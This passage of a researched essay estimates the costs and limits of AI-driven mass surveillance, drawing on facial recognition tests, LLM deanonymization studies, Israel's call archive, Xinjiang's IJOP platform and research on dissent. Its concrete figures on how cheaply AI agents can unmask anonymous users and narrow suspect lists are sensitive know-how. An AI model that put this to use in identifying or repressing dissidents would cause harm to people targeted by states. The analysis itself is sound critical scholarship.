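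At $50,000 each, those watchers would cost about $710 billion a year, or 23 times Patel's estimate for AI. Each would have 36 seconds an hour to spend on each person. A human watcher might still understand a scene better than a model that processes one still picture every ten seconds, but no realistic advantage in judgement would make up for the difference in cost.

AI surveillance would still need human reviewers. Patel's cameras would produce 10 million frames a second. If the software flagged only one frame in a million, it would raise 864,000 alerts a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 12,600 full-time staff. If it flagged one in ten thousand, checking them would take 1.26 million. The number of reviewers needed therefore depends more on how selective the software is than on how little it costs to process each frame. This estimate leaves aside whether the software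 identifies people correctly.

### Storing what people say

A system that analyses records has less to read than one that analyses camera images, because a message takes far fewer tokens than a picture and people send messages less often than the cameras' rate of one picture every ten seconds. At Patel's price and the 10,000 tokens per person per day used earlier for East Germany, reading all Americans' messages, payments and transcripts would cost about $124 million a year, 1/250 of the cost of reading the cameras.

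Sound takes more space than text, but not much by modern standards. Telephone systems can carry intelligible speech at 8 kilobits (8,000 bits) per second, or 3.6 megabytes an hour. Recording every American for sixteen hours a day would take 21 gigabytes per person per year, or about 7 exabytes (7 million terabytes) for the country. This is a generous upper limit for phone calls, because it includes nearly everything people say or hear while awake.

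Disk prices have recently risen while AI prices have fallen. Kretzschmar (2026), in *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, found a 20-terabyte drive on sale for $549.99, or $27.50 a terabyte, two years after buying the same model for $249.99. The drives that data centres buy cost about $40 a terabyte, judging by Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. At those two prices, enough disks to hold 7 exabytes would cost between about $200 million and $290 million, or less than a dollar a person. Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, attributes the increase to demand from AI data centres, so the AI boom has made recordings more expensive to store as well as cheaper to analyse.

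A government would still need servers, electricity and backup copies. It might also have trouble buying about 240,000 large drives at once, since Tom's Hardware reports that manufacturers have sold their supply through 2027. But even if the storage bill rose tenfold, it would be below $3 billion.

### Israel's archive of Palestinian calls

One real system for comparison is an archive of Palestinians' mobile phone calls that journalists uncovered in 2025. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reports that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, began storing the recordings on Microsoft's cloud servers in 2022 because its own servers were too small for a whole population's calls. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of the same investigation, the unit could previously store the calls of tens of thousands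 of suspects, and Microsoft's servers increased that to millions of people.

The unit usually kept calls for about a month, and longer when it wanted to. Officers no longer had to choose a target before recording him, so they could listen to calls he had made weeks before they took an interest in him. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers used the archive to prepare airstrikes and to find excuses to arrest people. Several also said it had prevented attacks on Israelis, though it did not prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

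Leaked files suggested that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, which the reporters equated with roughly 200 million hours of audio. That works out to about 128 kilobits a second, sixteen times the rate in the American calculation. The reporters may have converted terabytes to hours using a common rate for music files. If the unit did store calls at that rate, an equivalent American archive would need 114 exabytes of storage, and the disks would cost between $3.1 billion and $4.6 billion, still less than $14 a person.

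It is hard to tell how much of the data was phone calls, because other military units also used Microsoft's servers. CBS News later relayed a figure of up to 8,000 terabytes for the intercepted calls alone. The "million calls an hour" that officers talked about would add up to 720 million calls in a thirty-day month. If the average call lasted three minutes, a month of calls would fill about 130 terabytes at 8 kilobits a second and about 2,100 terabytes at 128. The reported archive was about four times the higher figure. Longer calls, longer storage or other kinds of files could explain the difference, but the comparison suggests that estimates based on highly compressed speech are too low.

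Disk prices are even less reliable as a guide to the full cost. Disks for 11,500 terabytes would cost about $460,000 at $40 a terabyte. Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, or at least $40 million a year. That money would also have paid for computing, security and future growth, and the unit hoped to expand the work tenfold. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been much cheaper. For about five million Palestinians, $40 million a year is $8 a person. At that rate, covering the United States would cost $2.7 billion a year, far more than the disks alone but much less than Patel's camera system.

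The reporting is better evidence that a state can store a population's calls than that AI can understand them all. It describes one automatic system, "noisy message", that scanned every text message between Palestinians in the West Bank for suspicious words and gave each a risk rating, but officers still listened to recorded calls themselves.

Microsoft first said it had no information about what the unit stored. In September 2025, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had cut off some storage and AI services. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft was storing or processing its data. The unit had apparently already moved the calls elsewhere, within days of the first report.

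### The three designs compared

The table compares the designs for the United States using a common set of assumptions, not measured costs. It uses Patel's price and frame rate. Disks cost $40 a terabyte, and each reviewer costs $100,000 a year. Video takes one megabit a second, and the government keeps it for thirty days. Each tag costs $100, lasts two years, and has a single lens that runs for sixteen hours a day. For records, each person makes fifteen minutes of calls a day, and transcription costs four cents an hour.

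| | Wearable monitor | Existing cameras | Phone, payment and message records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly everything, indoors and outdoors | People who pass a working camera | What people do by phone, card or computer |
| Storage | 73 exabytes | 32 exabytes | 0.1 exabytes for a full year of calls |
| Computing, in tokens a second | 23 billion on average | 10 billion | 39 million |
| Reviewers | 142,000 | 12,600 | 4,250 |
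| Yearly cost | $106 billion | $34 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Cost per resident | $310 | $100 | $5 |

The estimates of how many reviewers are needed assume that a reviewer spends one minute a week on each tag wearer and that cameras produce one alert per million frames. For records, they assume that the software flags one resident in a thousand each week and that an analyst spends half an hour on each person flagged. More frequent alerts or longer reviews would quickly increase the number of staff needed.

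Records provide so much information for their cost that a government would probably start with them and use cameras to fill gaps. Phone location histories already show where most people go. Cameras can also capture people who left their phones at home, and they show what people do when they arrive. The wearable monitor adds private conversations and indoor activity, but it costs about sixty times as much as the records, and everyone would have to wear it.

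### What the sums leave out

Households and businesses own most of the American cameras in Patel's sum. Many of these owners store their recordings on site, in a format that other systems cannot easily read. The government would need the owners' cooperation or legal power over them, but it would not need every owner to agree. If a journey passes ten cameras and the government has a 30 per cent chance of being able to use each one, the chance that it sees nothing is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 3 per cent. If the chance for each camera is 10 per cent, the chance that it sees nothing is 35 per cent. With patchy access, the government is therefore much more likely to miss a single conversation on a doorstep than the whole of a long trip.

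The pictures also have to reach the computers. Sending a 100-kilobyte still from every camera every ten seconds would take 8 terabits a second across the country, and continuous video at one megabit a second per camera would take 100 terabits a second. Tags would need up to 340 terabits a second, mostly over mobile networks that phone companies designed to carry more data to users than from them. Processing pictures inside the camera would avoid much of this traffic but would require replacing old cameras with ones that have suitable chips.

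Encryption mainly limits what the government could learn from the records. If an app encrypts messages from one phone to the other, the phone company can tell that someone is using the app but can't read the messages. To read them, the government would have to break into phones or require software on them. Otherwise it would have to make do with contacts, locations and payments. Bostrom points out that his tag would make code-breaking unnecessary, because its cameras could record what people typed and read. This is one reason the most expensive design is hard to replace with a cheaper one.

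Indoor spaces create a similar gap because street cameras can't film them. Americans spend nearly nine-tenths of their time indoors, much of it at home. Many rooms contain phones, televisions or smart speakers with microphones, but to listen through them, a government would need secret access to the devices or help from the companies that make them.

Maintenance is Pei's strongest point. If each of the 100 million cameras needed one half-hour visit a year, the work would take about 25,000 technicians and, at $50 an hour, cost $2.5 billion. That is slightly more than the AI would cost after one year's 13-fold fall in price. Tags would need charging every day, and if 1 per cent were broken, lost or flat at any time, 3.4 million Americans would be unmonitored. That gap would defeat Bostrom's purpose, which requires almost perfect coverage, but a ruler who wanted to find most of his opponents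 could tolerate it.

The best evidence for settling the disagreement between Patel and Pei would be the financial accounts of a city that had run AI on most of its public and private cameras for several years. The accounts would need to list spending on AI, reviewers, network links and repairs separately, and record how many cameras were working. They would support Patel if total spending fell roughly in line with the price of AI while the city watched more people. They would support Pei if AI became a small share of spending but the total hardly fell, because the city still had to pay reviewers and technicians.

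## What it would take to turn watching into control

Pei's research suggests that once a surveillance system has identified whom to arrest, the harder part is sending officers to find those people and make them comply. The journalist James Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, calls all-pervasive surveillance "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone", because existing language models could combine the intelligence and advise police on whom to arrest. But even the American crackdown he imagines ends in mass arrests, which would take a lot of police.

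Using a camera image to make someone obey takes five steps. A government that wants to stop people attending a banned meeting, for example, has to identify a woman filmed at the door, link the sighting to her phone, address and other records, judge whether she attended or was only delivering a parcel, decide how to respond, and enforce that decision. Mistakes at each step carry over to the next. If each step worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work 59 per cent of the time.

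### Identifying the person

Facial recognition makes very few mistakes in good conditions. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) covers software for a new national face-matching service in the UK. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a range of settings, the software found everyone in the database and wrongly matched nobody outside it. Ordinary products also do well at the easier task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a program ranked just above the middle of the field in American government tests missed about 1 per cent of true matches while accepting one false match in a million.

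Street cameras do worse. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), an official British test, used video of 401 actors and police cadets walking through London crowds. The software recognised people on its watchlist 89 per cent of the time, ranging from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent on another at Piccadilly Circus. The weather was sunny and the volunteers had been told not to look down at their phones, so recognition would probably be harder on a winter evening.

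The software wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 5,700 with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, and one in 57,000 with 1,800. False alerts grow in proportion to the list because each added face might resemble a passer-by. These rates imply about one false match for every 100 million comparisons, though they are rough because only three volunteers set off false alerts at that setting. If the list held all 340 million Americans, the average passer-by would resemble about three strangers closely enough to trigger an alert. Her own photograph would often score higher than theirs, but not if the camera had a poor view of her.

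A stricter setting would reduce false alerts but miss more people. The government could also shorten the list. If phone records showed that 2,000 people were near the camera, the software could compare her face with only theirs, and the chance of a false match would fall to about one in 50,000. Identifying everyone from street video therefore depends heavily on combining it with other records.

Errors can also fall much more heavily on some groups. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that another program, which British police use to search their national database of photographs, wrongly suggested matches for 5.5 per cent of black subjects, 4.0 per cent of Asian subjects and 0.04 per cent of white subjects. Police searched that database more than half a million times between 2018 and 2024, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied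 to use biased facial recognition technology*. In 2019 NIST, the American standards institute, found that true and false matches could not be told apart by score in at least 5 per cent of images, so a person had to decide.

### Joining the records

A face or a username is of little use until the government can connect it to a name, an address and a history. People often make the connection themselves. Ball points out that logging in to a delivery service with a social media account, even once, can tie that account to a real identity in data that American agencies can buy.

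Language models can now make many of these connections even when people never gave their names. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and links from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. AI agents then correctly identified 67 per cent of the users, and 90 per cent of the names the agents gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In a larger test, the researchers tried to match LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. With 99 per cent of answers correct, their system found 45 per cent of the matches, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older method.

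These results probably overstate the danger to people who take care to hide, because everyone in both tests had once publicly linked the account to a real name. People who write little are also harder to find, so someone who complains once is in much less danger than a dissident who posts every day for years. Lermen and colleagues tested this by matching people across film discussions on Reddit. At the 90 per cent setting, they found 3 per cent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned at least ten.

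Two other tests support the same conclusion. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents identified 79.2 per cent of people from sparse, anonymous Netflix ratings, compared with 56.0 per cent for an older technique. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used 822 invented interviews based on public facts about real people, and the best models named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of them. When the six strongest set-ups expressed high confidence, they were right 89 to 97 per cent of the time, so a police force could act on the confident answers and ignore the rest. Two of the five best models were open-weight, so a government could run them on its own computers without the developer's approval.

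Records can also be wrong, and joining them spreads the errors. If a man lends his phone to his cousin, the cousin's movements are recorded as his. Sania and colleagues cite reports that American national police databases are often out of date or mistaken, and thousands of local licence-plate cameras now check cars against them. Software can detect that two records disagree, but someone usually has to ask who carries the phone.

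### Judging intent or breach

A camera can detect some offences directly, such as speeding or being outside during a curfew, but it cannot detect an intention. A government looking for people who plan violence therefore has to infer intent from messages, purchases and contacts that nearly always have an innocent explanation.

Even an extremely accurate system would then flag mostly innocent people, because the base rate is so low. The base rate is the share of a population that really has the trait a system looks for. Suppose that 10,000 of 340 million Americans are plotting an attack. A system has 99 per cent sensitivity, so it flags 99 per cent of the plotters, and 99.9 per cent specificity, so it leaves alone 99.9 per cent of everyone else:

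- plotters it flags: 10,000 × 0.99 = 9,900
- others it flags: 339,990,000 × 0.001 = about 340,000
- share of flags that are right: 9,900 ÷ 349,900 = 2.8 per cent

The other 97 per cent are false positives, innocent people whom the system flags. Police could reduce their number by running a second check on everyone flagged. The table assumes that this check catches 90 per cent of the plotters in this group. If it is independent of the first check, it also clears 99 per cent of the innocent people.

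| | Plotters still flagged | Others still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 9,900 | 340,000 | 2.8% |
| After an independent second check | 8,910 | 3,400 | 72% |
| After a second check that clears only 80% of the others | 8,910 | 68,000 | 12% |

The last row shows what may happen if the checks are not independent. A journalist who writes about extremists reads their websites and talks to them. If the first check flags her for her contacts, a second check of her browsing will probably flag her too, because her contacts and browsing both reflect her job. Similarly, two language models trained on similar text may misread the same joke.

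A human reviewer does not solve this problem if he trusts the machine. The Israeli military has said that its analysts verified the targets recommended by Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. But Sania and colleagues cite reporting that analysts spent only 20 seconds on each target, checking that it was male. Such a check would miss most of the important mistakes.

The number of innocent people flagged also depends on how often the system runs. If the system in the example ran every week and flagged different innocent people each time, it would wrongly flag about 17 million Americans in a year. If an officer spent a week on each flag, a single run would occupy about 7,000 officers for a year, which a large country could manage. A new set of flags every week would occupy 350,000 officers permanently, about half of all American police.

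Nobody could be sure of the accuracy figures either. To measure sensitivity, the government would need a large group of known plotters who resembled the ones it had not yet caught. But real attackers are few, their methods change, and arrests give the police the most information about the kinds of people they were already watching.

Two British police forces show how much the base rate matters. According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office, 2,067 of the 2,077 live facial recognition alerts that London's Metropolitan Police received in 2024–25 were correct. That is roughly one correct alert for every 1,500 of the more than three million faces scanned. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false. The false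 alert rate was tiny for both forces, but the transport police apparently had far fewer wanted people walking past. They have since extended the trial to the Underground, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026).

### A ruler who accepts mistakes

The base-rate problem is a strong argument against using such a system in a country where police need evidence and courts release the innocent, but a much weaker one when the ruler does not mind arresting innocent people. In the example, he could catch 99 per cent of the plotters by detaining everyone the first check flagged, about one American in 1,000. That is less than a fifth of the number already in the country's prisons and jails.

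He could also frighten people with a system whose flags are usually wrong. In the example, a plotter has a 99 per cent chance of arrest, while someone who is not plotting has a 0.1 per cent chance. Giving up the plot therefore makes arrest 990 times less likely, even though 97 per cent of the people in custody are innocent. Arresting so many innocent people is unfair, but it can still deter plotting, because deterrence depends on how much safer a person becomes by obeying. The ruler loses this advantage only if his police arrest people almost at random, so that obeying gives almost no protection.

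A ruler may not need to judge people's intentions. In sources that Sania and colleagues collected, past protesters reported that police in Moscow arrested them before major holidays, when no protest was yet planned. The police could do this with only a list of past protesters and a camera that could recognise them.

Accuracy still matters for a purpose like Bostrom's, which requires catching nearly everyone. The two checks together miss 1,090 of the 10,000 plotters.

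### Deciding on a response and enforcing it

After a correct alert, someone still has to decide whether to act on it. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists a deployment in the city centre on 19 December 2025 that scanned 21,818 faces and produced 14 alerts, all correct. Six led to arrests, one to another outcome and seven to no action.

Officers also have to be close enough to stop the person. During a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, police fixed cameras to lampposts and monitored them remotely, but officers waited in the street to make the stops, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The cameras scanned almost half a million faces with one false alert. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than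 170 arrests. The software saved officers from searching the crowd for wanted faces, but they still had to make the arrests.

Faster alerts can leave less time to notice a mistake. *Dragnet Surveillance by Design* (Shahid, 2026) describes how a camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread the licence plate of Brandon Upchurch's truck in April 2024 and reported the truck as stolen. Police reached him within minutes, set a dog on him and arrested him. Comparing the alert with the plate on the truck would probably have exposed the error. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but Upchurch lost his job and his home. He received a $35,000 settlement.

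### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang comes closest to a working system that covers all five steps. Police and other officials used it in a campaign of mass detention against Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims that began in late 2016. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) draws on the work of a security company that reverse-engineered a November 2017 version of the app officials used to communicate with the platform. The investigators could not enter the central system, but the app revealed much of the information it collected and many of the instructions officials received.

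The platform collected data from cameras, some of which could recognise faces or see in the dark, and from devices that recorded the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints, housing estates and schools supplied records of who came and went. The platform also monitored electricity use and petrol stations, and appeared to receive details of parcel deliveries. Officials visited homes to record details such as a person's height, blood type and car colour. All of this went into a file under the person's identity number.

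The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who had returned from abroad, had too many children, seldom used the front door, or had stopped using a smartphone. It also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Under one simple rule, the platform prompted officers to investigate anyone who drove a car registered to someone else. Human Rights Watch concluded that gathering information on real terrorism did not seem to be a central goal.

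Checkpoints turned some of these judgements into limits on movement. According to procurement documents, the platform sent some checkpoints warnings in real time, so officers could stop a person who tried to pass. The authorities could confine one person to his home district, keep another out of public places and stop a third from leaving China. Officials called the checkpoints "filters" or "sieves". The restrictions were close to those of Mao's time, but workers the authorities trusted could move around as the economy required.

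Most other responses needed people. The platform sent officers "investigative missions", instructing them to question a person or his relatives, search his phone and report whether he seemed suspicious. From 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents regularly, about one for every 65 of the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims. That was a higher ratio than the Stasi had with its full-time staff, though most of the visitors came from other government jobs. One official complained that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red.

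The app also monitored the officials. It logged their locations when they submitted information and scored how well they completed their tasks. During the campaign, the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal, so refusing an assignment was dangerous.

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious between 19 and 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64 per cent) to "education and training", the official term for the camps. They placed 2,096 under preventive surveillance and only 706 (3 per cent) in criminal detention. They could not detain another 5,508 for the time being.

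The same bulletin explains why so many flags produced no result. Some people had moved, and others used phones registered to someone else or carried another person's identity papers. Some had died, but their documents were still in use. Local officials also found it awkward to deal with students and fellow public employees. The regional command told them to solve these problems by going into homes and making enquiries, with the help of neighbourhood organisations and ten-household groups whose members watched one another. The platform could detect incorrect records, but correcting them required the party's organisation.

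Wrongful detention resulted largely from policy. Another leaked order, *IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019), instructed officials to put anyone they could not yet clear of suspicion in "concentrated training", investigate further, and report within three days. A system that detains everyone it cannot clear needs little accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture who appear to have gone through the same process, in which the platform flagged them and officials then evaluated them and sent them to camps. The Chinese government denied that the detention camps existed and called the leaked bulletins "pure fabrication and fake news", according to ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published them.

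By 2019, credible estimates put the number of people in the camps at up to one million. Holding that many people took buildings, guards, food and transport, which the software did not supply. Present-day AI could do much of the reading and report-writing that wore officials out in 2017, and could probably resolve some of the mismatched identities. With it, officials would still have needed the camps and might have filled them faster.

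### Automatic fines and blocked access

Some penalties require no camp and hardly any officers. In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, published on Schneier on Security in July 2026, Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney forecast a system in which cameras and software detect someone littering or jaywalking, add the offence to an official record, and immediately notify and fine the person. They compare it to automated speed cameras "on steroids" that can enforce any rule. In one of their examples, cameras at a Beijing junction recognised Lao Duan, who was on a blacklist for unpaid loans. A billboard then displayed his face, name and identity number, which punished him without anyone having to stop him.

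The base rate is much more favourable for minor offences, because they are common. Suppose that 1 per cent of Americans jaywalk on a given day and that a system is as accurate as the one that searched for plotters. Each day it would fine about 3.37 million people correctly and 337,000 wrongly, so 91 per cent of the fines would be right. The government would still issue about 123 million wrongful fines a year. If people appealed one in ten of these and each appeal took half an hour, about 3,000 full-time staff could handle them.

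Such appeals might not be fair. In *AI and Microdirectives*, an earlier essay with Schneier, Penney asks how a defendant could cross-examine a computer, or challenge a machine's reading of rules too numerous for anyone to know. A government could cut its staff further by not allowing appeals.

To collect fines automatically, a government needs not only cameras but also a way to know which account belongs to which person and to take money from it. To block someone from trains or shops, it needs similar control over tickets, payments or doors. The person must also depend on these systems, because someone who can pay cash, borrow a friend's card or walk to work can avoid much of the penalty. The government would therefore gain the most control where nearly everyone pays by phone and a few companies process the payments.

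Automatic penalties would solve only some of the problems officials faced in Xinjiang. A man who had moved away would still lose access to his bank account. But if he was using someone else's identity papers, the software would fine the owner of those papers, and could repeat the mistake every day until somebody investigated.

They also work best on people who have something to lose and are willing to comply. A fine does little to deter someone with no money, and blocking ticket sales does not stop a crowd that has already gathered. Even speed cameras rely on force, because a driver who ignores enough fines may eventually face the police. A few officers can deal with a few people who hold out. If hundreds of thousands hold out, the government needs either a large force or a willingness to cut them all off, and cutting them off would also deprive businesses of workers and customers.

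Records from a city that replaced many of its enforcement officers with automatic penalties could settle how far AI removes the staffing limit. They would need to show how many officers remained each year and how many people obeyed after a penalty, with separate figures for those who had at first refused. If the refusers kept giving in as the number of officers fell, Patel would be right that control no longer needs many people. Pei would be right that many people are still needed if the refusers gave in only where officers could still reach them.

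## Whether AI surveillance reduces dissent

Amodei expects AI surveillance to suppress opposition before it can grow. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, warn that it will "suffocate the very foundations of healthy democratic societies". Pei attributes most of China's control to the people who use the technology, which suggests that the technology does less by itself. Kuran's work on revolutions gives another reason for doubt, because a frightened public can look content until it revolts.

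Less dissent could mean fewer protests, less critical speech or less discontent. The best study of protests finds that facial recognition helps Chinese police prevent some of them. Experiments find that reminders of surveillance make people slightly less willing to speak. There is much less evidence that surveillance reduces discontent.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Comparing unrest in places with and without AI surveillance could make it look as if AI caused unrest, because police buy more of it after unrest occurs. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this pattern by matching 9,267 unrest events in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly 3 million government procurement contracts. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of the contracts with facial recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government above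 a county) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely a figure varies, its security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

The economists needed something that affects unrest but does not depend on how much AI the police own, and they chose the weather. A storm can keep people at home, while extreme weather can cause hardship that people then protest about. Weather alone predicts little, because on most days nobody is about to protest. They therefore combined 18 weather measures with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day, and had a statistical procedure pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They then tested whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where police had already bought more AI. In simplified form, their equation is:

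unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather) + other factors

Here *b* is the effect of protest-friendly weather in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, and *c* is the change in that effect for each extra standard deviation of AI. They estimated *b* at 0.92 and *c* at −0.23, so one extra standard deviation of AI reduces the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Weather that would have brought 20 more unrest events with average AI would bring 15 instead.

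The reduction in unrest was larger where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. The paper describes this reduction as half, but its coefficients imply slightly more than 60 per cent, which would leave about eight of the 20 events. Cameras without AI did not reduce unrest.

The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The result also applies more to surges in unrest than to its usual level. In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had almost as much unrest as others, and those with high levels of both AI and cameras had more, perhaps because their police had bought the equipment after earlier trouble.

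Governments that buy AI might simply be richer or better run, which could prevent unrest in other ways. To check this, Beraja and colleagues repeated the test using AI purchases by public bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools. The estimated effect was only about a fifth as large and could not be distinguished from zero. Controlling for earlier police hiring hardly changed the main result. These checks make good government an unlikely explanation, but police forces may adopt new tactics when they buy AI, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

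The unrest figures come from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. Only about a quarter of the events are protests, and the rest are demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. Censorship could distort the results if it were heaviest where police buy the most AI. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally left local unrest alone and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. Even so, the database would miss a protest that no journalist reported.

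*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026), a conference paper, reaches a similar conclusion from a much larger count of protests. It compares 136,330 protests in China with facial recognition purchases and with cameras that software found in 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. They reduced protests within 200 metres, but some protests may have moved a few streets away. The paper's explanation is that cameras make people careful about where they gather, whereas facial recognition lets police find organisers in advance. Finding organisers in advance is the preventive repression in Dragu and Lupu's model. But comparing cities gives weaker evidence of cause than the weather test, because cities differ in many other ways.

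Beraja and colleagues describe AI as one component of the Chinese state's power to coerce, and do not think it is the main source of the country's political stability. But they found that buying AI to control unrest helps improve the technology. Companies that won a security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest were producing about ten more software products two years later, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of this was commercial software, and the companies also became more likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI after a protest may therefore have better AI for controlling the next one, and governments abroad may get better AI too.

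### Replacing benefits with arrests

Surveillance may also change how a ruler treats people who never protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2021) starts from the vertical information problem, which is that a ruler does not know what individual citizens think. Discontented citizens include radicals, who might organise a protest, and moderates, who might join one. Radicals are expensive to buy off and may protest anyway. A ruler who cannot identify them can still keep the moderates at home by co-opting them with public services. Once he can identify the radicals, he can target them with repression and spend less on everyone else.

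Suppose a town has 1,000 discontented people, ten of whom would organise a protest. Better services for all 1,000 cost $100,000, and jailing one person costs $2,000. If the police don't know who the ten are, they would have to jail about 900 people to catch nine of the ten, at a cost of $1.8 million, far more than the services. But if surveillance narrows the suspects to 30, the police can jail them all for $60,000, and the ruler saves money by doing that and cutting the services.

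Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that China's central government began funding in 2001. Its first phase provided population databases, identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations, and software that searched websites for keywords. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

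Some places completed their systems earlier than others. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, ahead of roughly 280 others. For the second phase, 660 counties and districts piloted the cameras in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in counties with a system) − (change in counties without one)

This removes permanent differences, such as one county always having been richer. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is plausible because their spending and arrests had followed similar trends before.

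| Outcome | Phase | Difference in counties with a system |
|---|---|---|
| Public security spending | Databases and identity checks | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
| Welfare spending | Databases and identity checks | 31 million yuan lower per county |
| Farm spending | Databases and identity checks | 10 million yuan lower per county |
| Education spending | Databases and identity checks | No clear difference |
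| Political arrests | Street cameras | 0.08 to 0.10 more per county each year |
| Hospital beds | Street cameras | 2.4% fewer |

The average county had only 0.13 recorded political arrests a year, so arrests nearly doubled where cameras were installed. The increase is small in absolute terms, about 60 more arrests a year across all the pilot counties. The records come from human rights organisations and probably miss many cases.

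Spending on services still grew in counties with a surveillance system, but more slowly than elsewhere. The shortfall was about 60 per cent larger than the extra spending on security, so that spending cannot explain all of it. Some of the other evidence on services is weaker. Xu also treats lower harvests of grain and oil crops as a sign of less government support for farming, but harvests may have been lower because counties that installed street cameras were turning farmland into suburbs.

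Xu measures what officials did but does not establish whether protests declined as a result. The difference in arrests had also disappeared by 2017. This could mean that the system had worked, because police had already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or that it had stopped working, because dissidents had learned to hide.

Most of this technology was simpler than today's AI. Language models would narrow a list of suspects much better than a keyword search, so the theory predicts that rulers will now rely even more on arrests and less on services. The Golden Shield data are too old to test that prediction.

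### Getting used to being watched

Surveillance may have less effect once it is familiar. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (2026), Chen and Zhan studied two Chinese pilot projects that coincided with national social surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant with the authorities, but the effect faded, and adding more surveillance did not sustain it. They argue that people at first watch their own behaviour and one another's, then get used to the system and reassess the risk of disobeying.

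Bentham expected prisoners to test their inspectors in much the same way. Outside a prison, people learn that a camera is harmless when they break a rule in front of it and nothing happens. AI could help a government teach them otherwise by automatically fining every offence.

Political dissent may also return more slowly than everyday disobedience, because testing a traffic camera carries little risk, while finding out how the police respond to a banned protest could mean prison. Beraja and colleagues cannot show whether the effect of facial recognition wears off, because they measure all the AI that police have bought so far without separating new systems from old ones.

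### Chilling effects in democracies

Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 gave researchers an unusual chance to study chilling effects, because millions of people learned about the same surveillance at once. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Jon Penney found that significantly fewer people viewed 48 Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects after the disclosures. Marthews and Tucker found a significant fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, using data from 41 countries. The NSA was collecting data well before the disclosures, so both studies measured the effect of finding out about surveillance.

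Before-and-after studies cannot easily rule out the effects of other changes at the same time. Festic and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised experiment on 827 internet users in Switzerland. Over six weeks in 2023, participants received 19 prompts, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Whether a prompt mentioned data collection was random. For example, some people read about new abortion bans in American states, while others read about women who deleted period-tracking apps because they feared how someone might use the data.

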